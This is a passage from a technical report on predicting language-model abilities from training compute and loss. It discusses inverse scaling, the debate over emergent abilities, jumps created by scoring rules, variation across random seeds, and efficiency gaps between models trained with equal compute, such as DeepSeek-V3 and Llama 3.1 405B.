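- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, a pattern related to the debate over whether abilities appear suddenly.

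On some tasks, larger models score worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Researchers collected examples in a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, but the outcome can mislead a model. Among earlier models, accuracy fell as size increased, but OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed this trend. A forecast based on the earlier models would have given GPT-4 a low score, so even a clear trend over several models may not predict how the next one will perform.

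The 39% may not hold for language models in general. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks may have looked irregular only because they were too hard for models of that size. The pattern also depends on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores were nonmonotonic in the data from Gadre and colleagues, who used fewer answer options, but improved cleanly in another group's models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

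Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between two training datasets, as it did on the question-answering task CoQA, or create a gap where there was none. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on code, the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss.

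Most of these tests are also easy by present standards. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC-Challenge. Accurate forecasts on such tests are therefore weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate on the harder tests that separate today's strongest models.

### The effect of wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer alone. The usual scoring program counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too, which that loss doesn't include. The table shows four imaginary models answering the same three-option question.

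| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of wrong option 1 | Probability of wrong option 2 | Loss on correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | wrong |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.20 | right |

Models A and B have the same loss, but only A answers correctly. Model C answers incorrectly despite having the lowest loss. Model D has the highest loss but still answers correctly, because it gives much of its probability to text that is not among the options. The loss determines whether a model answers correctly only when the model gives the correct option more than half of the probability.

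In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions followed training compute under different scoring methods. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong reduced that share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

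Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't average out over a large test. When probability moves from a weak wrong option to a strong one, the model's answer can flip, and an opposite flip on another question won't necessarily cancel it. They also found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but that for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

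Some forecasts succeeded anyway, probably because the wrong options follow a typical pattern within a series of similar models, and the fitted accuracy curve includes that pattern without anyone having to model it. Modelling it explicitly has had mixed results. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong options into account, the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 9.4% to 5.4% on ARC-Easy but rose from 1.3% to 18.3% on MMLU.

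### Equal loss with different training data

A curve that relates loss to ability holds only for models trained on similar data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training) that varied in training data, tokenizer, model size and architecture. Changing the data substantially shifted the relation between loss on general text and loss on correct test answers, while changing the other factors had little effect.

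Six of their models, for example, have about 420 million parameters each and had trained on about 8 billion tokens, so each had used roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Three use the Llama architecture and three use Mamba, a very different design.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
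| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 were trained with the same compute and have the same loss on general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on the test answers is 0.74 lower. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, and its advantage is greatest on exam questions. On MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model's loss is 2.24 and the C4 model's is 5.33. On HellaSwag, the C4 model is slightly better. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but a higher loss on the test answers than either FineWeb-Edu model.

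The two architectures have similar results when trained on the same data, although the FineWeb-Edu pair still differs by 0.16. So models with equal loss have nearly equal ability if they were also trained on the same data. The evidence comes mainly from small models, and it concerns loss on the answers rather than accuracy, which is harder to predict because it also depends on how the model scores the wrong options.

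Krajewski and colleagues trained their main series of models on a mix that was 15% code and 10% mathematics, and scores on programming and mathematics tests rose with compute. When they trained another series on C4 alone, accuracy on eight general tests still followed regular curves, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. More compute barely improved those scores because the data contained too little code and mathematics.

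### When the recipe changes

Differences in data and training methods help explain why some forecasts succeed and others fail. A developer that keeps both constant can forecast its models' average score across tasks well, and can often forecast the score on a single test if its small models already do better than chance. The same curve may not hold for another developer's model.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used S-shaped curves to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from loss. The predictions were off by an average of 3.56 points, even though they were based on each model's true loss. The error was about four times as large for model families that were not in the fit as for new runs of models that were.

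NeuNeu, the paper's alternative, is a small neural network that assumes no particular curve. It takes the model's test scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, and forecasts the scores for the rest of the run. Its forecasts missed by 1.99 points on average. Most of its advantage over the S-shaped curves seems to come from the early scores. On the ten standard tests that the paper lists separately, the curves missed by an average of 3.6 points, a version of NeuNeu without information about loss by 2.1, and the full network by 1.8. NeuNeu is therefore useful mainly to someone who can already test the model during training.

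In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) forecast scores more accurately on some tasks than others. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 to fit a formula that predicts scores from training compute and prompt length. Then they applied it to Llama 2 70B, which has the same recipe and more than five times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model. The forecasts missed by 0.2 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on common sense and 2.5 on translation.

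For four models from Google and Alibaba, the formula's predictions were off by 6.8 points on average. Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points higher on common sense than predicted, while Gemma 2 27B scored 10 points lower. Gemma 2 9B was closer in compute to the fitted models than Llama 2 70B was, yet its average error was more than twice as large, so distance in compute doesn't explain the difference. Someone who knows a model's training compute but not its recipe should expect errors more like those for the Gemma models.

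## Do some abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

On some tests, scores stay near chance across a series of models and then climb steeply in the next larger one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks in the previous section showed this breakthrough pattern. Part of the suddenness comes from scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers. But researchers have also found abrupt changes, mostly in small models, when they used more gradual measures.

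The debate involves three separate questions: whether the scoring rule creates the jump, whether anyone could have forecast it from smaller models, and whether users would care which rule was used. Users may care a great deal about a jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule, and a real change inside a model may be predictable.

### The reported jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Most later work uses this definition. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

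Arithmetic is the best-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. GPT-3 models of these sizes were trained with about 10^22, 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, DeepMind's smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, but the largest, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, scored more than 20 points above chance.

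A flat trend was also misleading on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance even at their largest sizes, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the ordinary left-to-right design and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

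These examples don't show how sudden the changes were. GPT-3's two largest versions differ about 13-fold in compute, and with no model in between, nobody can tell whether the addition score rose steeply or steadily from 8% to 80%. The compute threshold for an ability also varies between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to improve at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and Google's LaMDA at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues note that better training data could lower the threshold.

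### How a scoring rule can create a jump

A smooth improvement can look like a jump if a test accepts only perfect answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, begin with a loss per token that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (c/N)^a

The probability of the correct token, p = e^(−loss), therefore rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, then

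probability of a perfect answer = p^L

The table shows the result for a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 50% to 70%, the model gets two more tokens right per answer, but its exact-match score barely rises. As p rises from 80% to 95%, the score climbs from 11% to 60%. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. The formula is only approximate because tokens are not independent, as the paper notes.

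A small test makes the jump look sharper. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, it will probably get no answers right on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability altogether.

A forecaster can predict this kind of jump by using the logarithm of p^L, which equals L × ln p and changes smoothly. This helps explain why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding results by fitting a curve to the logarithm of the pass rate.

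Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, performance jumped on problems with long answers. The improvement became gradual when the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes answered correctly. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

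Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so the team turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the jumps that one of the original researchers had labelled by hand came from two scoring rules: exact match, and marking a multiple-choice answer as right or wrong. The team could also change the metric for LaMDA, and its jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

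They also noted that a search for jumps might turn up some by chance, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations.

Finally, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Models that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when the team counted a sequence as correct only if the model classified every character in it correctly.

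The image experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump. The arithmetic and LaMDA results are more direct evidence that this happened in language models, though they cover only a few tasks. The paper limits its conclusion to some of the reported abilities and says that language models may have others that are truly emergent.

### When the harsh metric is the useful one

Replacing a metric with a smoother one may remove the jump without removing the reason people cared about it. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 earns partial credit under edit distance because it is only one token away, but it is wrong by 7,000 and useless to someone who needs the sum.

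Long tasks have the same property. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task 8% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 61% of the time. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore gives the user a model that usually works instead of one that usually fails. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that the measure policymakers care about most may itself be discontinuous.

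Partial credit makes sense for other tasks, such as translation, where a result with two wrong words may still be useful. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no study that tests whether people's judgements of quality have sharp thresholds.

A forecaster may find it easiest to predict the success rate per step, which changes gradually, and then use it to calculate the success rate for the whole task. The forecaster also needs to know how many steps the task has, whether mistakes tend to occur together, and whether the model can correct them. A small error in the per-step prediction matters more on a long task. On a 50-step task, predicting 98% per step instead of 99% would lower the forecast for the whole task from 61% to 36%.

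### Jumps that remain with smoother metrics

Some abrupt changes in ability remain when the metric is changed. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks throughout training. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

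Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which has no cutoff. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-option test by giving every option a probability of 25%. It improved because the models became less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at choosing the right one. The same effect could account for some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores, although Du and colleagues did not test LaMDA.

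Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve shows a bend more than a leap. A simple forecast would still have missed it. The team also trained 28 smaller models with at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult tasks. Extrapolating from those results would have predicted chance scores for the 32-billion-parameter model too, which used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, so it can't be used as a general warning level.

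Snell and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and found that it stayed flat and then rose. Berti and colleagues point to four BIG-Bench tasks, including French–English translation, where sharp gains remained under metrics that give partial credit. The translation example is weaker evidence because its metric, BLEU, compares sequences of several words and can itself change sharply, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations.

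Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the share of biographies was below a certain level, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The transition was still sharp when the researchers measured loss, so it is hard to attribute to a scoring rule. Sudden learning can therefore depend on the training data as well as on model size.

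### Differences between runs with the same design

Most scaling studies train only one model at each size. Every training run begins with random parameters and sees its data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. If the outcome of training depends partly on the seed, the results can show a jump at a size that has no special importance.

Suppose successful training runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But someone who trained one model at each size might see scores of 0, 0, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size.

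In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in very small models. They trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, while the most common result changed abruptly. The one real threshold was between two and three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

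The two groups remained when the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so the scoring rule wasn't the only cause of the split.

Repeating the experiment with full training runs of large models would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised parts of their final layers and trained them further on mixes of web news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mix. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the larger models scored around or above 25%. The models near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the results are evidence more about learning how to answer than about gaining knowledge. The repeats also only approximate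 separate training runs, since models of each size started from mostly the same parameters.

Ordinary training loss varied smoothly around a single value, with no such split. This fits the earlier evidence that loss is easier to predict than performance on particular tasks.

Chance differences may also explain why large collections of models look smoother than a single series. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of two leaderboard collections, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp jump with size. But the models came from many developers with different recipes, which could blur jumps that occur at different sizes.

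Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the model for the change. They studied Pythia, a public series of models with copies saved throughout training. There were ten models, each trained from a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier in training on average.

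In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, changes occurred in some of the model's attention heads, which determine how much it uses each earlier token when it processes the current one. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token the model needed to copy.

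To check whether these changes caused the improvement, the researchers inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance. They found similar results on three other tasks, including one in which the model had to work out which person a sentence referred to.

This is good evidence that abrupt internal changes can cause abrupt gains. But the tasks were simple, and the largest Pythia model in the experiment was trained with only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. A complicated ability that depends on many such patterns might develop more gradually.

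### Many small jumps can form a smooth loss curve

A model's loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns skills suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta. They also assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first.

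Let the fraction of predictions that need skill number k be

p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

After the model has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss above the irreducible level comes from the skills it still lacks:

remaining loss ∝ sum of p_k for all k > n ≈ constant × n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, and the remaining loss is proportional to N^−α. The model-size term in the Chinchilla formula has the same form, with an exponent of 0.34.

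With that exponent, doubling the number of skills lowers the remaining loss by about 21%. For a model that already has 1,000 skills, learning one more lowers it by only about 0.03%. That drop would be too small to notice on the loss curve, but the model could go from failing to passing a test that depends on the new skill.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the idea with 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a small network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others. Larger networks solved more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on each task fell suddenly, but the average loss over all the tasks followed a smooth power law.

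On real text, in Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved over several sizes. The researchers suggest that most predictions use several skills at once. That explanation makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then fit both sudden and gradual improvement.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to derive a formula for loss when the supply of new text is limited. If the theory is even roughly right, a forecast of the loss gives a fair idea of how many skills a model will learn, but not which ones, because that depends on how often the training text requires each skill.

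### Attempts to forecast a jump

When every existing model scores at chance, the scores show no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, they began to beat chance at an even higher loss.

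They modelled the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the chance score, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then fitted a second formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k(log D)^a + C

Finally, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

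The team fitted the formulas to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, improvement began at a loss within 0.1 of the predicted value. That margin is fairly loose, because according to the refitted Chinchilla formula, raising compute from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.11, even when the compute is split optimally between model size and training data. But many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

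The method could predict ahead by a factor of up to 4.3 in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 on the mathematics problems, but only 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If training compute grows fourfold a year, even the largest of these factors represents only about one year of growth. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores covered a factor of 1,000, but the smaller models in that case could already solve some of the problems.

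Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test, APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that models trained the same way would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because they had no larger Llama 2 model.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, asked instead when an ability will appear during a particular training run. The experiments used tiny two-layer models and focused on induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared before and continue it in the same way. An attention head that focuses on the previous token usually develops first, so Howe used it as an early sign that induction would appear.

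In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, the sign appeared about 975 steps before the ability, or roughly 15% of the training time. The rank correlation between their timings was 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but gave only about 50 steps of warning. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and tested it on new runs with a different model width and a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs.

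The warning sign could also give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The sign appeared in all ten. Also requiring an early change in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms.

Howe does not claim that the method is ready for frontier models. Researchers know which internal change precedes induction, but they have no comparable warning sign for most of the abilities that worry them. Developers have only one run of each frontier model, so they can't calibrate the rule on dozens of similar runs. The method also needs repeated measurements inside the model during training, so someone who knows only how much compute the developer used can't apply it.

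## How much do models trained with equal compute differ?

Models trained with equal compute can differ in ability as much as typical models whose compute differs by a factor of 40. Errors in the compute figures explain some of this difference, but training data, design and the use of stronger models in training also matter. Compute is still a good guide to which of two models is better when one used a hundred times as much as the other, but it is only slightly better than chance when one used twice as much.

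### Similar scores from an eleventh of the compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, more than eleven times as much. Meta also used about eleven times as many chip-hours, 30.8 million compared with DeepSeek's 2.8 million on similar chips.

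DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, using the same program and settings.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | loss in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next in a scene | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| RACE-High | reading comprehension | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| NaturalQuestions | factual questions | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 87.1 | 84.4 |
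| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 90.1 | 72.5 |

Llama was trained with eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but its loss on the Pile is only 1.1% lower. That much extra compute should lower the loss by 2 to 3%, using either the original or the refitted Chinchilla constants. The two models score about the same on general English tests, and Llama is better at reading comprehension. DeepSeek-V3 leads by 10 points or more in programming, mathematics and Chinese. Its training data was mostly in English and Chinese, and its developers had raised the share of mathematics and code.

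The models showed a similar pattern after post-training. They tied on MMLU, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% against 51.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 42.0% against 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. DeepSeek chose and ran the tests itself, so small differences deserve little weight, but the large ones are hard to dismiss.

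### The spread across 809 models

A single pair can't show how common such gaps are. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open models from a public leaderboard, and many were modified versions of the same base model. The team left out reasoning models, because it had no data on their inference compute. It estimated training compute as 6ND and fitted the equation

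ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where y is the score on MMLU-Pro, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The period effect covers improvements that all developers shared over time. The developer effect is the average advantage of one company's models over those of small developers. The model effect is the part of a model's score that its compute, release period and developer don't explain.

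Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Any of the other effects can therefore be converted into compute, with 0.79 in log-odds equivalent to a tenfold increase.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the developer's identity explained 14 to 18%. The largest share, 47%, was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%. Mertens and colleagues attribute the increase to excluding small developers, whose models vary for many idiosyncratic reasons.

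The developer effects were large. DeepSeek's models did as well as small developers' models that used 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's did as well as those that used 60 times as much. Models from a single company also varied widely. When the team ranked the major developers' models by model effect, the model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. On the hardest problems in MATH (Level 5), the gap was 186-fold.

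Compute also mattered less among large models. When the team split the major developers' models at the median compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half but only 0.47 in the upper half, enough to raise a large model's score from 50% to 61%.

### Why compute's share varies so much

The same paper reports that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models, the best of their time. Its estimate is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the latest. These are shares of a single model's fitted score, so they are compatible with the 32%, which is a share of the differences among all the models. In the paper's data, the compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold, far more than any efficiency effect.

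The share of variation that compute explains depends on how widely compute varies in the sample:

share = (bs)²/((bs)² + v²)

Here b is the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, s is the standard deviation of log10 compute, and v is the standard deviation of everything else that affects the score. The table uses b = 0.79 and sets v to 0.5, about the scatter of the major developers' model effects.

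| Typical spread of compute in the sample | Share of variation explained by compute |
|---|---|
| factor of 2 | 18% |
| factor of 10 | 71% |
| factor of 100 | 91% |

The scatter around the trend is the same in every row, so a forecast from compute would be equally uncertain in all three samples. A high share may mean only that the sample included very small and very large models. Epoch AI notes a similar effect in correlations between benchmarks, which tend to be high when the tested models range from GPT-2 to the latest systems and can be much lower when all the models come from one recent year.

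Narrowing the range also had the expected effect in the 809-model study. After the split at the median, the developer's identity explained up to 34% of the variation in one half.

### Doubtful compute figures

The frontier result depends heavily on compute figures that the developers never published. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, using guesses about its size and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That figure is probably about ten times too high. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run imply 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Outside estimates reported in *GPT 4.5* put the model at about ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one-eighth of the LifeArchitect.ai figure for GPT-4.5.

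Correcting GPT-4.5's compute estimate would change the comparison with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 2.5 higher. In the published analysis, extra compute adds 2.9, more than the whole improvement, so GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient. If its training compute was 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the fitted equation stays the same, extra compute adds 2.0, which is still most of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 looks only slightly inefficient.

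The team repeated its analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model. Its listed compute of 10^25.8 FLOP is 18 times too high, and matches what 6ND gives if N counts all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V3 beats Llama 2 70B by 1.8 log-odds. Compute accounts for 1.5 of that with the listed figure but only 0.5 with the corrected one. The claim that compute drives the frontier is therefore much better supported for GPT-4.5 than for DeepSeek-V3.

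If the team counted other mixture-of-experts models in the same way, part of the 41-fold gap is also an error in the compute figures.

The largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

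### From efficiency gaps to a range of scores

The 41-fold gap equals about 1.6 powers of ten. Each power of ten corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds, so the 10th and 90th percentile scores are about 1.27 log-odds apart. If the expected score lies midway between them, 80% of models should score within 0.64 of it.

| Expected score | Range for four models in five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12 to 32% |
| 40% | 26 to 56% |
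| 60% | 44 to 74% |
| 80% | 68 to 88% |
| 90% | 83 to 94% |

These ranges assume the forecaster knows the model's developer and release period as well as its compute. Not knowing the developer adds a lot of uncertainty. For example, a model expected to score 60% with DeepSeek's estimated developer effect would be expected to score 82% with Microsoft's.

The same numbers give an estimate of how often a model with more compute should score higher, if the model effects follow a bell curve and the two models come from equally efficient developers in the same period. A model with twice the compute should score higher about 63% of the time, one with ten times the compute about 87%, and one with a hundred times about 99%. The trend is flatter for large models, so a model with ten times the compute would score higher only about 75% of the time if the scatter is the same.

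Epoch AI found a narrower scatter when it estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each of several benchmarks, read off the compute that matched a model's score on each, and took the median. To check the method, it left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. By comparison, the 41-fold gap puts four models in five within a factor of 6.4 of the trend.

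Part of the improvement comes from using many benchmarks, because a model's unusual strength at one kind of task has less effect on the median. Epoch AI also used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which removed much of the scatter in advance. Its check covered only a handful of models. For one of them, an earlier mixture-of-experts model called DeepSeek-V2, the estimate from benchmark scores was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek had used 1.0 × 10^24.

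Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score close to chance on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5 it adds about 17 points, but scores vary much more around the trend. Llama 3.1 405B should have scored about 13 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 according to the GPQA trend, but it scored 8 points lower, a difference of about 21 points from the prediction.

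### The best scores at a given compute

The best score that anyone has reached with a given amount of compute may be easier to predict than the score of a typical model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated a boundary that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute should fall below:

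boundary = y₀ + R/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

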